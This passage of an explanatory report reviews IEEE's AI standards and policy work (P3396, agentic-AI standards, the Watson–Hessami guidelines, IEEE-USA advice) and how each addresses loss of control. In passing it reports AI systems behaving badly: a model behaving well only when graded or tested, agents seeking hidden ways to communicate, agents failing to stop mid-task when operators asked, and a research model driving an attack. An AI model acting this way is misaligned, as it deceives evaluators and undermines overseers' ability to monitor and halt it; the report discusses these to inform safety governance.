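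IEEE says CertifAIEd is compatible with the European Union's AI Act. But it is not a harmonised standard, so a certified company would still have to show regulators that it meets the act's requirements.

### Standards for generative models and agents

IEEE's Computer Society is developing several standards outside the P7000 series that apply to newer kinds of AI. The broadest is P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility, which IEEE authorised in September 2023. IEEE says it will cover the whole life of an AI application and consider the role of AI in decision-making and "human agency". That phrase could apply equally to people losing control of an AI system and to a student who lets a chatbot make all her choices.

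Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) give a clearer account of the reasoning behind P3396 in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. They distinguish process risks, which come from how people build or operate a system, from outcome risks, which appear in its outputs and their effects on the world. They argue that the governance of generative AI should prioritize outcome risks.

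There is a good case for this. People are harmed by what a system does, and a customer or regulator can often examine a model's outputs but not its training. Catastrophic harm would also count as an outcome. But a dangerous model may produce good outputs until its circumstances change. Anyone who tested Anthropic's Hacker-Opus only when it had no clear grader to satisfy would have missed the danger, even though the way Anthropic trained it gave good reason to worry. Most of the AGI committee's advice, by contrast, was about process.

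Two other projects deal with agents. One is IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, or P3709, which dates from September 2025. Its stated scope is a technical framework that "addresses commercial utilization". This should cover an agent that a company sells to a bank, but may not cover an unreleased research model that a developer runs only for its own tests, such as the one that drove most of the July attack.

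IEEE's *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, or P3945, followed in February 2026. It is meant for factories and will define agents' roles and how data moves between them, so that many agents can work together securely and reliably. For example, if the architecture lets an agent that schedules deliveries send only delivery times to an agent that controls a furnace, any other message is easy to spot. This would help with agents that interfere with each other by accident, but less with agents that look for other ways to communicate, as OpenAI's did.

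Neither scope mentions loss of control or catastrophe. The working groups could still add requirements on shutdown or containment, since both projects are unfinished.

The IEEE Reliability Society, which co-sponsored the fail-safe standard, also runs the TRUE AI Initiative. IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes its aim as "trustworthy, robust, understandable, and explainable AI" for systems where reliability and safety are critical. The AGI committee's goals also included robust and understandable systems, but reliability engineers had wanted both long before anyone applied those goals to AGI.

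### Are the agentic AI safety guidelines an IEEE document?

Guidelines associated with Nell Watson, an AI ethicist, and Ali Hessami, a systems engineer, come much closer to the AGI chapter. On the *Safer Agentic AI* website, Watson and Hessami list nine areas that developers should attend to, including goal alignment, value alignment, transparency, security and "goal termination". They warn that an agent's mistakes "can compound before humans notice or intervene". The publisher of their book of the same name is more direct, describing it as covering "the challenges of maintaining human control over increasingly autonomous systems".

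Goal termination means having proper procedures for finishing a task and retiring a system. It overlaps with corrigibility but is not the same. An agent that reliably stops when its work is done has terminated its goal properly, but the AGI committee also wanted agents to stop partway through a task if an operator asked. Some of the agents that Biyani and colleagues tested had trouble doing this.

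The guidelines are easy to mistake for an IEEE publication. The website introduces Watson as chair of "IEEE's Agentic AI Expert Focus Group", and the subtitle of the first volume, from September 2024, includes a very similar name. Hessami chaired the working group for IEEE 7000 and is vice-chair of IEEE's ethics certification programme. The guidelines have nine drivers, which keep a system safe, and seven inhibitors, which push it towards unsafe behaviour. CertifAIEd also uses drivers and inhibitors.

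But IEEE did not publish the guidelines. The library record lists *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024) as a working paper published by the Universal Ethics Community of Practice Working Group. The website also credits a community of practice. *A Blueprint for Safer Agentic AI Adoption*, an article from the book's publisher, Kogan Page, refers readers to IEEE for a different document, the P3394 standard, which was still in development.

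The guidelines are therefore best described as independent work by people who also hold positions at IEEE. They have not gone through an IEEE ballot, and a company that follows them cannot claim to conform to an IEEE standard. A working group would need permission to turn them into a standard, because their licence does not allow anyone to publish an adapted version without it.

They don't seem to come from the AGI chapter either. The website lists 34 regular and occasional contributors, none of whom belonged to the six-member AGI committee of 2016. They may resemble the chapter only because both groups read the same research on AI safety.

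### IEEE-USA's advice to government

Parts of IEEE also take positions on AI within their own fields. For example, the board of its Professional Communication Society approved *Professional Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Professional Communication* (2025). IEEE-USA, which represents nearly 150,000 members in the United States, has a much wider remit. Its AI Policy Committee writes position statements, which IEEE-USA says its staff use to lobby Congress and federal agencies.

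In November 2023, IEEE-USA's board adopted *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The worst harm it mentions is "critical failures, and even the loss of life", which could describe a single car crash. It does not mention loss of control or superintelligence. Most of its advice would suit any powerful technology. It recommends that government invest in research, train workers, use existing law where possible, and hold developers liable for the harm they cause.

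Three of its recommendations would nevertheless help with advanced AI. First, IEEE-USA wants the government to find ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause tests to "misinform decision makers or the public" about risk. The committee may have had ordinary flaws in mind, such as a model trained on the test questions. But the wording also covers a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves well only during the test.

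Second, the government should clarify whether outsiders may legally reverse engineer, modify and evaluate companies' AI systems. Evaluators such as METR depend heavily on developers' cooperation. Clear permission might protect a researcher who found a dangerous fault in a public model, though it would not give evaluators a copy of a secret one.

Third, IEEE-USA asks for an approach to open-source AI that weighs the benefits of cooperation against the danger of giving people "harmful AI capabilities that are scalable". This resembles the AGI committee's advice to share safety research freely but think harder before publishing anything else. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, though it can correct or withdraw one that runs on its own computers.

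IEEE-USA is more willing than the AGI committee to use the law. It wants the government to require audits and deny companies immunity from liability, whereas the committee relied on voluntary review boards. IEEE-USA does not cite the AGI chapter. It cites its own earlier work, including a paper on regulating AI using IEEE 1012, a standard for checking that systems, software and hardware meet their requirements. The positions are IEEE-USA's alone and, according to a disclaimer, do not necessarily reflect the views of IEEE.

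### After the incidents of summer 2026

When checked in October 2026, the Global Initiative's page did not mention the summer's AI break-ins or the pauses in training that followed. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on 20 August, urging organisations to run agents in sandboxes, keep people in charge of them and tightly control what they can access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency called the advice interim and promised formal guidance later.

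IEEE could not have drafted and balloted a standard that quickly, but the Global Initiative does not need a ballot to publish its members' opinions.
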